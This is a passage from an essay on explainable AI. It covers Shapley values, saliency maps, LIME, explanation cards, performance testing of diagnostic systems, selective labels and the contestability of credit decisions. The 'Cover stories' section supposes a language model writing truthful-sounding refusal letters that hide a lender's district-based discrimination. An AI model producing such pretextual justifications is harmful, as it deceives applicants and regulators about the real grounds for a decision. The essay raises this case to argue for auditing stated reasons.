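The applicant could not have worked this out from the Shapley shares. Subtracting the 12.5 points for credit use from 40% leaves 27.5%, which suggests that paying down debt would not be enough. In fact it would, because it also removes the 15 points that come from the combination. A second model could even produce the same shares and require a different remedy:

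| | Model in the example | Model with no interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 10% |
| Missed payment only | 20% | 27.5% |
| High credit use only | 15% | 22.5% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |
| Share of missed payment | 17.5 points | 17.5 points |
| Share of high credit use | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Result if credit use falls | Approved | Refused |

The counterfactuals are also incomplete. They show an auditor that either change would bring approval, but not that the missed payment counts for more or that the applicant was 15 points over the limit. A lender that wants to help refused applicants should therefore give them counterfactuals, which show how to get a different decision, and keep the Shapley values, which divide up a prediction, for staff who are examining the model.

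Shares can also differ in what they measure. Rawal and colleagues propose a share based on how much knowing an input helps predict the model's output. They calculate it from predictions the model has already made, so it needs no extra queries. For a 30-year-old with an estimated 23.5% chance of diabetes, their method counts age as lowering the estimate, while SHAP counts it as raising the estimate. Both can be right, since SHAP measures the effect of changing the age the model receives. But a doctor who saw only one of the charts could easily misread it.

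### Saliency maps

For images, developers often use a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most influenced the output. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel p, how much the network's score for a label would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker:

saliency of p = |∂S / ∂xₚ|

S is the score for the label and xₚ is the brightness of the pixel. The program then shows the largest values as bright patches over the image. It needs access to the inside of the network to calculate these values.

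A map shows where the evidence is but not how the network used it. Leblanc repeats Rudin's comparison to an estate agent who says only that the roof and the back garden determined the price of a house. Knowing where to look can still help an expert. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they had such maps. The maps made experts more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

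### Useful falsehoods

Critics call after-the-fact explanations rationalisations because these explanations work differently from the black-box model and sometimes don't match its outputs. Fleisher accepts both points but argues that such explanations can still give people significant understanding, because good scientific models have the same two faults.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It assumes that molecules take up almost no space and do not attract each other. No such molecules exist, and philosophers call this kind of deliberate falsehood an idealisation. The law's predictions are sometimes very inaccurate, but a student who learns it still gains some understanding of why pressure builds up in a sealed container when it gets hot.

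Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods help in similar ways. A linear model is simple enough to work out by hand. It gives most inputs an effect of zero, so the reader can see that they made no important difference to this case. It also leaves out very large changes to the inputs, so an applicant can concentrate on small ones they might actually make. Similarly, biologists studying why vampire bats share food use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually, because this isolates the long-term benefit of sharing from everything else that affects bats.

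But some simplifications mislead. *SIDEs* (2024) gives the example of a Dutch pollution model from 2021. To save computation, the health institute RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. RIVM later dropped the assumption because it overstated farms' share of the pollution. The gas law also contains falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be what makes a simplification bad. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) proposes that a simplified explanation is useful if people keep in mind where and how it departs from the truth. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, but an applicant who reads that a missed payment added 20 points has no comparable knowledge of LIME.

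Researchers also disagree about what people come to understand from these explanations. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argued that an approximation need not be strictly true to help people understand a model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) accepts a weaker claim, that explanations can give people a general grasp of a model under some conditions, but denies that they can show why the model behaves as it does. Fleisher claims more, giving the example of a man who understands why a lender refused him a loan.

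Refused applicants need this stronger kind of understanding, and Fleisher sets a stricter condition for explanations given to them. If a lender cites low income as the reason for a refusal, low income must have been the main factor in the decision. An idealised explanation may leave out minor factors, but it must identify the main one correctly. Fleisher admits that existing methods often disagree about which factors matter most, and claims only that there is no objection in principle to developing them.

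*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) recommends simplified models for a narrower purpose, which is teaching trained professionals to predict a system's decisions and anticipate how it might fail. This limit seems sensible because professionals see many cases and can learn where the simplification is wrong, whereas most applicants see only their own case.

### Explanation cards

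The supplier of an explanation could also state its limits. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes a card that sets out what the recipient can and cannot conclude. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she needs $14,000 to get a loan. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the bank would also accept more than $14,000, and that being two years older won't matter. If the model is erratic enough, either assumption could be false even though the bank's statement is true.

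Günther and colleagues wrote a sample card for an applicant in a German credit data set. It advises the applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The advice holds for any larger sum and any housing situation, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The card also warns that a new job or another dependant could change the result. Few applicants would have guessed the condition about the checking account. The model is a decision tree, so its owner can read such conditions directly from it. The owner of a neural network would need further calculations to find them, and might discover that the advice holds only within a uselessly narrow range, which the card would then have to disclose.

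Another card is for doctors who use SHAP with a model of heart disease. Suppose SHAP gives age a share of −0.22 for a patient of 43 and zero for a patient of 53. A doctor might infer that the younger patient's estimated risk would be higher if they were older, but it could be lower, because changing the age can also change the shares of the other inputs. The card shows how the prediction changes when only age changes, for this patient and the 50 most similar ones. If the results differ widely, the doctor knows not to draw the inference.

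Günther and colleagues suggest such cards could help companies meet the EU AI Act's transparency duties, but they haven't yet tested whether applicants or doctors make fewer mistakes with a card.

### Explaining a readable model

The problem with age and heart disease disappears if the model is additive, with no pair terms. Each Shapley value then equals the input's own contribution minus the average of that contribution, and changing one input doesn't affect the Shapley values of the others. This supports Leblanc's argument that explanation methods and interpretable models complement each other. Anyone who doubts an explanation of a readable model can check it against the model. The explanation is also likely to be more accurate, because there is less to simplify. Leblanc cites a study in which methods of ranking inputs disagreed less as the number of inputs fell.

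Explanation methods show things that are hard to see in a readable model, such as which inputs matter most across all applicants. A counterfactual search could also list changes that would get an applicant approved, and the lender's staff could check each one against the model.

This is a good argument for using explanation methods, but a weaker one for using them with a black box. Most of the benefits Leblanc describes depend on having a readable model to check the explanation against, and Leblanc still wants researchers to confirm those benefits by experiment.

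## The case for judging systems by tested performance

Rudin and the defenders of after-the-fact explanation both want someone to be able to give reasons for a model's output. A third group thinks neither a readable model nor an explanation should be a condition of use. They argue that evidence that a system works well on its task protects patients, borrowers and defendants, and that regulators should ask for this evidence first. Most of them write about medicine, where the view is most plausible.

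### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, set out a well-known version of the argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had good evidence that the drug helped patients, even though they lacked a good explanation of how.

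Convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more of the breast made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because more of them developed cancer and died than in the control group.

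London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than explanation where knowledge of causes is incomplete. Choosing a readable model that misses more tumours harms a hospital's patients, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Rudin could accept much of this, since her rule applies only where an interpretable model predicts equally well, but the two disagree about cases where it predicts less well.

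London would require more than a good benchmark score. Regulators would approve each system for a specific task, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. Developers would test it on data from several settings and look for situations in which it fails. They would then compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows patients from the start and measures outcomes that matter to them. Hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

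On London's view, limiting the pneumonia model to predicting deaths under usual care would have prevented the asthma problem. But without a readable rule, the problem might have come to light only in a prospective trial, after doctors had sent some asthmatic patients home.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. If doctors ignore a system, its accuracy when tested alone doesn't help patients. London's standard can account for this objection, because a trial in real clinics would measure the results doctors get with the system.

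### What people want interpretability for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake. They want to know that a model's outputs are justified, or that it doesn't discriminate, or what to do when it disagrees with an expert. There are often other ways to find out. An auditor who suspects discrimination can compare error rates between groups and examine the training data, and may learn more from this than from the model's weights.

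Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) supply a theory of why test results can be enough to justify belief. They draw on reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people trust a thermometer on these grounds without knowing how it works. For an algorithm, Durán and Jongsma look to four kinds of evidence:

- checks that the program does what its designers intended and that its results match known cases
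- tests of whether the results hold up when conditions change
- the record of success and failure of similar methods
- the judgment of experts in the field

If a system has proved reliable in testing, a doctor may have good reason to believe its diagnosis. The doctor may still lack sufficient reason to act on it, because the right treatment also depends on what the patient values.

### False reassurance

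Some advocates of testing also argue that explanations of medical AI can do harm. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) discuss saliency maps on chest X-rays. A map may highlight the part of the lung where a radiologist would look for pneumonia, but that area contains many features, and the map doesn't show which of them the network used. The radiologist will naturally assume that the network used the same features a radiologist would. The map then seems to confirm a diagnosis that may rest on something irrelevant. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, though they still think explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

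Boris Babic and colleagues similarly warned in 2021 that a simple model that imitates a black box gives doctors only a feeling of understanding it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes an example Babic used at a conference the following year. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk says it was because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. If everyone the judge refused wore orange, this explanation would fit the record perfectly, but the shirt might still have nothing to do with the decision. Babic also objected that LIME's explanations are unstable, since new data can move the model's boundary between yes and no and change the explanation with it. He compared AI to prescription drugs, which patients take without knowing the biology because they trust the process that approved them.

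These arguments show that explanations can mislead, but not how often. The experiment in which saliency maps helped radiologists overrule a mistaken system suggests that explanations can also help. Anyone who thinks medicine should rely on trial results should also want trials of explanations before dismissing them.

### A diagnostic system and its test

Recent results suggest that insisting on explanations could mean giving up larger gains in accuracy than before. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which uses a language model to play a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online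 references, and 22% without them. It also reports that on a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

If those figures carried over to real patients, a hospital that refused to use the system until someone could explain it would miss 47 more diagnoses in every 100 hard cases. Whether they carry over depends on how the test worked. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the method in an earlier version of the study:

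1. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. It asks questions or orders tests, and a second language model answers from the full case file.
3. If the file doesn't contain the result of a test, the second model invents one that fits the rest of the case.
4. The doctor or system commits to one diagnosis.
5. A third language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's care would be largely the same.

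The setup is careful for a simulation. The model was deliberately made to invent results because answering "not available" had revealed which tests the original doctors had not thought worth ordering. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and concluded that none leaked the diagnosis. Physicians' grades also mostly agreed with the third model's.

Microsoft's simulation still leaves much untested. The simulated patient answers from an orderly case file, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. Journal cases end in a definite and usually interesting diagnosis, so they can't be used to measure how often the system would send a healthy person for a biopsy. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams, and didn't measure the quality of treatment or what happened to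 patients.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, came closer to clinical practice. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of actual emergency patients at several points in their care. It matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). But the hospital had already treated these patients, so nobody acted on the model's answers. Microsoft now plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. The study will use real patients instead of simulated ones, but comparing the two assessments won't show whether patients do better when doctors use the system.

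By London's standard, these early results are promising, but the systems still need the equivalent of a treatment's main trial. GMJ News reports in *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) that researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* similarly consider current benchmarks inadequate and want standardised tests on realistic clinical tasks before hospitals adopt such systems.

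### Whether machines face a double standard

People are also black boxes. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

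John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is unrealistic to demand more explanation from machines than from people. A judge explains a sentence by citing facts, rules and aims, and is not expected to describe the brain activity behind the decision. They would ask for the same kind of explanation from a machine.

This is a good argument against requiring every model to be readable, but it does little to support requiring no reasons at all, because people have to give reasons when the stakes are high. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, points out that the demands on human decision makers are strict and codified for legal decisions and much looser elsewhere. He adds that someone who asks why a bank rejected their application wants a justification as well as a cause. A court that held judges and machines to the same standard would have to require both to justify their decisions.

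The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that some situations, including some in automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Transparency is useful there because engineers who find a software fault after a crash can correct it in every car, which nobody can do for human drivers. A fault in a lender's model also affects every applicant, not just those who see one prejudiced loan officer.

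A model is much easier to test than a person. An auditor can run a million loan applications through it, change one fact in each and run them again. A loan officer given the same applications twice would notice the repetition. A model's wide use is a reason to examine it more closely, and testing is one way to do so.

Another reply is that officials can be questioned and held responsible. A lawyer can ask an immigration officer whether they read a particular document. The officer's account of their own thinking may be wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict, but the lawyer can compare it with the file, and a superior can discipline the officer or reverse the decision. A model can't be held responsible in this way, so responsibility has to fall on the people who chose it or acted on its output. Müller thinks people currently want explainable AI to let the humans who use a system explain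 the decisions they based on it. An officer who knows only that the system is usually right can say very little about the particular case.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The case for testing depends on being able to find out whether the system was right. A hospital often can, because the disease becomes apparent over time or a biopsy confirms it or rules it out, but a lender can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

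Suppose a lender uses a model to decide 1,000 applications, approving 600 and refusing 400. Of the 600 borrowers, 570 repay and 30 default, so the lender can truthfully report that 95% of its approvals were correct. The model was right in 970 of the 1,000 cases if all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, but in only 570 if they would all have repaid. Its accuracy therefore lies between 57% and 97%, and more data of the same kind will not narrow the range.

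Courts have the same problem with defendants they detain before trial, who have no chance to miss a hearing or commit a crime outside. Immigration authorities have the same problem with people they refuse visas. In each case, outcomes are missing for the people the decision hurts most.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem and proposed a partial solution. Suppose two judges see similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, of whom 9 go on to offend. The strict judge releases 80 out of 100, of whom 7 offend. Researchers have the model pick the 10 riskiest of the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. If 5 of those 10 offended, detaining all 10 would have left 80 people released, of whom 4 offended, compared with the strict judge's 7. Researchers know all these outcomes because the lenient judge released all 90 people.

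The method works only if the judges' cases are similar, and it can't test the model on the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained. A lender can also approve a few applicants at random from below the cut-off and see who repays, which costs money but produces real evidence. A court could hardly run the same experiment by releasing people it believes are dangerous.

Here a readable model has an advantage over testing. The toy lender never lends to people with short credit histories, so it never collects the data that might show they repay. Its performance figures could look excellent for decades, but an auditor who could read the rule could immediately ask the lender to justify the exclusion.

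### New patients and new places

A system's test results apply to the group it was tested on and can differ in another group, even if the system itself is unchanged. Suppose a system flags 90% of people who have a disease and clears 90% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 180 of them and 80 healthy people, so about 69% of its alarms are correct. In a general practice where 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 18 of them and 98 healthy people, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct.

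Error rates often change as well. In 2021 hundreds of hospitals were using a model from the medical records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it that year on their own hospital's patients, its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

Advocates of testing can fairly point out that a test exposed this failure. They would conclude that each hospital should test a system on its own patients and repeat the test when the patients, equipment or software change. That seems right, but such testing is expensive, and small hospitals may have too few cases to detect a decline quickly. Knowing which inputs a model relies on would help them guess in advance whether it will work on their patients.

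### An error inside a good average

A system that is right for 95% of people may be right much less often for a minority of them. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 belong to a minority, the system can be right for only 35 of them and still reach 95% overall by being right for 915 of the other 950. Testers can find this difference if they record who belongs to the minority and test enough of its members. They can also divide the results by age, sex or diagnosis, but each division leaves fewer people in each group, and they can't keep dividing until each group is one person.

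MAI-DxO scored 83%, so it got about 52 of the 304 hard cases wrong. The score is an excellent reason to consult the system, but a doctor can't tell from it whether the system will be wrong about the next patient. Similarly, a lender's accuracy on other people doesn't help a refused borrower whose file lists a missed payment that never happened.

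## The case for reasons that can be challenged

A borrower who is denied a loan over a missed payment that never happened needs a way to show the lender its mistake. Some philosophers and lawyers argue from such cases that anyone who loses out from a high-stakes decision should get reasons they can check and dispute. An account of what drove the model's output, or even the model's full formula, may not provide such reasons, because either can leave unclear whether the decision was defensible.

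Suppose the toy lender changes its rule to deduct 10 points from anyone who applies between midnight and 4 a.m. An applicant whose score drops from 65 to 55 as a result knows exactly what caused the refusal. A justification would also give the lender's reasons for counting the hour against them, such as evidence that night-time applicants default more often and a policy that permits the lender to use that evidence. The applicant could then reply that the evidence is old, that the policy is unlawful, or that they applied at 2 a.m. because they work night shifts.

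### Readable rules with no rationale

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two complaints about machine learning. A model is "inscrutable" if its rules are too numerous and complex for people to follow, and "nonintuitive" if people can follow the rules but can't think of a sensible explanation for them. Building an interpretable model solves only the first problem. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Anyone could understand that rule, but nobody could tell from reading it whether it was a good one.

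Selbst and Barocas think people usually rely on intuition to judge a rule once it has been described to them. That worked in the pneumonia study, where doctors could see that the asthma rule was dangerous. But organisations use machine learning partly to find patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition is a poor guide to those. Requiring rules to rest on causes instead of correlations wouldn't help much, because the real causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

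Their remedy is for developers to document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. The toy lender, for instance, would have to record whether it checked who applies at night and why it kept the rule. Such records can show that a lender took care, but a careful lender can still adopt an unfair rule.

### A right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan around them, and hold decision makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She applies the right to public and private institutions that people can't realistically avoid.

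Planning mostly requires causal explanations, such as what generally helps people repay their loans. Holding someone to account requires a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for applying it. Vredenburgh illustrates the difference with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, but had received no negative feedback at work since his diagnosis. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would have done nothing. They would have needed the employers' reasons for thinking that the test predicted good work, because an applicant could dispute those reasons.

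She also discusses an Australian government algorithm that issued mistaken welfare debts because it spread each person's income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when they claim benefits. The algorithm assigns them $1,000 in every fortnight, so they seem to have claimed while earning. The fruit picker would only need to know the rule and the assumption behind it to spot this mistake, without seeing any code or knowing what officials were thinking.

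To keep costs down, Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it. If an algorithm is very complex, she would accept a simpler set of rules that approximates it. This concession weakens her proposal, because an applicant could spend months disputing a rule that had nothing to do with their refusal. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject the right itself in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

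### How a judge decides and what a judge writes

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the grounds they offer for it. Like Zerilli and colleagues, Górski draws a comparison with a judge, who must give reasons but needn't describe brain activity. A Polish judge may consult an expert, but can't justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

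Suppose a bank tells an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% to the rejection. Górski calls this kind of technical explanation a "regulatory fiction", because the bank formally complies with its duty to explain but gives the applicant little they can use. A justification might instead say that the bank's policy excludes people with a missed payment in the past year, that the applicant's file records one in March, and that no exception applies. The applicant could challenge any of these three claims.

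The evidence that technical explanations are useless to applicants is fairly weak. Górski cites research in which lawyers struggled to make sense of the passages that explanation methods had highlighted in a text, a task quite different from a borrower reading about a loan. The figure for age might be very useful to someone who suspects age discrimination, and Górski accepts that an applicant could use such information in court. The stronger objection to technical explanations is that the figure doesn't establish whether the bank was entitled to consider age at all.

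### Changing the outcome or correcting it

Many explanations are meant to offer recourse, which is what a person can do to get a different decision next time. Recourse takes the present decision as correct, whereas contestability is the ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. Advice to cut credit use to 30% is a form of recourse. An applicant refused credit over a missed payment can contest the refusal with a bank statement proving that the payment was made.

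Selbst and Barocas object that recourse shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the people who designed the system to the people it affects. An applicant who follows the lender's advice may spend a year satisfying a rule that the lender should never have used.

Recourse and challenges to a decision also tend to require different information. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that recourse depends on things a person can change, such as savings or work experience. A challenge for discrimination usually depends on things they can't easily change, such as race or age. A lender that searches for the most achievable change will therefore tend to leave out the counterfactuals that would reveal discrimination.

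### Two standards of correctness

To show that a decision was wrong, a person needs a standard for what would have been right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) bases this standard on the decision maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so its decision is normatively correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't. "Normatively correct" here means correct by the bank's own principles, whether or not those principles are morally right.

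The bank can't see the future, so it has to accept some risk. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows this rule:

approve if p(x) > τ, otherwise refuse

Here x represents the applicant's true features, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those features repays, and τ is the lowest probability the bank will accept. The bank has only its model's estimate of p(x) and its record of x, and either may be wrong.

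Suppose the bank requires a probability of repayment above 80%. If an applicant's true features imply 85% but the model estimates 75%, the refusal is epistemically incorrect. It could still be normatively correct, for instance if the applicant would have lost their job and defaulted. If another applicant's true features imply 70%, the bank is epistemically correct to refuse them, even if they would have repaid.

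Freiesleben and colleagues use these standards to define four levels of contestability, here from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision gets the applicant's actual outcome wrong | Overlooked facts |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't follow from the applicant's true features | Wrong input data, or equally good models that disagree |
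| Somewhere contestability | The model would decide some similar case wrongly | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with sound intuitions |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar case | LIME, combined with sound intuitions |

They argue that only an error at one of the top two levels is grounds for reversing a decision. Most models get some similar case wrong, so the decision about the applicant may still be right despite an error at the lower two levels.

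### Errors near the applicant

They prove this with a deliberately bad model. Each applicant has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, and their true chance of repaying equals x. The bank approves anyone above 50%. Its model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. Four applicants would get these results:

| x | True chance | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
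|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.65 | 65% | 70% | Approve | Approve |

A counterfactual tells the applicant at 0.20 that the bank would have approved them at 0.26. The applicant may rightly object that two such similar people should get the same decision. But the bank's mistake is approving the person at 0.26, so the refusal stands.

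For the applicant at 0.60, LIME correctly shows that a higher x lowers the model's estimate. The applicant knows that a higher x should raise it, so they have found a real fault in the model. But the bank still makes the right decision about them and everyone else near 0.60.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar oddity with real data. They trained a large decision tree on German credit records and searched for the refused applicant closest to approval. This person had asked for 1,344 marks, and the tree would have approved a request for 38 marks more. Clearly, either the refusal at 1,344 marks or the approval at 1,382 was a mistake. The example is also weak evidence about real lenders, because the tree was right only 68% of the time, and a lender could reach 70% on this data by approving everyone.

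The third method, Anchors, finds conditions under which a model almost always makes the same decision in similar cases. A smaller tree refused all 83 applicants in its training data who had certain types of checking account and wanted a loan for longer than 31 months. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this with an intuitive rule that people with enough savings should get such loans. Only 10 of the 83 had enough savings. If that rule is sound, the tree was wrong about those 10, but the other 73 can't use that error to overturn their own refusals.

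The 10 refused applicants are in a much stronger position than "somewhere contestability" suggests. If their savings are sufficient grounds for approval, their refusals were epistemically incorrect. They don't need Anchors to show this, since they already know their savings and the bank's decision. Their case rests on a good reason for approval, and the explanation from Anchors adds only which conditions led to the refusal.

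### Equally good models that disagree

Models that are about equally accurate can give different results for the same person, as the two breast-lesion scores did. Freiesleben and colleagues propose that lenders train a sample of such models, for instance from different random starting points, and tell each applicant how many gave the same result as the decision.

Suppose 60 of 100 equally good models refuse an applicant and 40 approve. The 60 are wrong if approval is correct, and the 40 are wrong if refusal is correct, so a lender that picked one of the models at random had at least a 40% chance of picking one that was wrong about this applicant.

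This is a good reason to review the case, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. The 40% is the risk the lender took when it chose a model. If the 60 models are right, the lender happened to choose well. Disagreement shows that the decision depended partly on luck, and someone still has to find out which answer is correct. Even if all 100 models agreed, they could be wrong, because they may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

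### Wrong input data

Wrong data is the simplest ground for reversing a decision. Suppose an applicant to the toy lender has 6 years of history, 30% credit use and one missed payment on file. They score 50 + 18 − 15 = 53, and the lender refuses them. If they prove that they made the payment, their score rises to 68 and the lender should approve them.

Applicants therefore need to see the data the lender holds about them and find out what the model would decide with corrected values. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest letting applicants submit a limited number of alternative inputs. The argument for reversing a refusal assumes that the model gives the right answer when the data are right. A lender that relies on the model to refuse people can hardly deny this.

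### Overlooked facts

A decision can also follow correctly from the model's inputs but be wrong because the model lacked relevant information. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of using AI to cheat, who presents drafts, handwritten notes and a version history of the essay.

The same can happen with a loan. Suppose that of 100 past borrowers with the same recorded features as an applicant, 70 repaid. A bank that requires a repayment chance above 80% would therefore refuse the loan. But 20 of the 100 had just signed a permanent job contract, and 19 of those 20 repaid. If the applicant has also just signed one, the best estimate of their chance of repaying is 95%, and the bank should approve the loan.

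Banks will rarely have such neat figures for the evidence an applicant brings. An employee would have to judge how much the contract matters, and the applicant would have to argue that it does. Challenges will also not correct every mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant who has all the evidence against them but later wins the lottery and repays the loan.

### Enough evidence for a review

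Huang and Grote agree with Freiesleben and colleagues that a single counterfactual is rarely enough to contest a decision, that showing people their records is the best way to find a data error, and that people should be able to test several changes of their own choosing. But while Freiesleben and colleagues look for grounds to overturn a decision, Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review. The applicant who would have got a loan by asking for 38 marks more might well meet this lower standard, even though nobody yet knows which decision was the mistake.

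They also differ on discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections to a bank's standards and the data behind them. Huang and Grote treat the counterfactual "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" as grounds for demanding that an employer revoke its decision, even if the applicant doesn't show that they would have been good at the job. This seems right, because an employer shouldn't be able to defend racial discrimination by showing that its predictions were accurate.

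But the relevant counterfactual may be hard to find. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if it treated her as white or as a man, but accept her if it treated her as a white man. Checking every combination of three such characteristics takes 7 tests, and checking ten takes 1,023. An employer could also disclose only harmless counterfactuals, such as "you would have got the job with a PhD". Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose the tests themselves.

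Counterfactuals can also help people find overlooked facts. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue, and who learns from a counterfactual that the rating depends on his diet. Vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. The counterfactual helps him see which medical fact to raise, though it doesn't prove the rating wrong.

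He would need some medical knowledge to make the connection, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers help people choose their tests and interpret the results. Selbst and Barocas give another reason for such help, which is that people who experiment with a complicated model may settle on a simple but false rule that fits the few results they have seen. Case workers would cost money, and institutions would have to limit the number of tests to protect private data and stop people from reconstructing the model.

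### Cover stories

A justification that someone writes after a decision may have nothing to do with how they made it. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and think it is better to face any trade-off between interpretability and accuracy openly. They criticize technical explanations, but a legal-sounding justification may be even more misleading because it is more persuasive. Górski acknowledges that language models could write "seemingly convincing" justifications from a case file, and proposes to support them with logical rules that express expert knowledge of the system.

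Logical rules alone may not solve the problem. Suppose a lender's model refuses nearly everyone from one district. After each refusal, a language model searches the applicant's file for a ground for refusal that the lending policy allows and writes a letter citing it. One applicant did miss a payment, and the policy permits refusal for that. Every statement in the letter is true, but the lender routinely approves people from other districts who have missed a payment.

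Someone therefore has to check the stated reason against the process. They could rerun the application without the missed payment, then with an address in another district. If only the new address changes the result, the stated reason is probably a cover story. They should also check the score, because a genuine reason may not change the result on its own. Removing the missed payment raises the score of the toy lender's first applicant from 38 to 53, so the missed payment counted, even though the lender would still refuse.

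They could also check whether the lender refused other people with the same missed payment. An applicant can't do this alone, so a regulator or court would need access to the lender's past decisions as well as its model.

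## Do interpretable models predict less accurately?

Rudin's case against black boxes depends on how often an interpretable model predicts as accurately as a black box. Many engineers have assumed that it rarely does. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA illustrated a funding call with a chart in which accuracy fell as explainability rose. Rudin points out that the chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data. Researchers have since measured the difference in accuracy many times, and the results depend heavily on the type of data.

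### Three rules against COMPAS

The best-known comparison used a program called CORELS, which learns short lists of if-then rules. From Florida court records it produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

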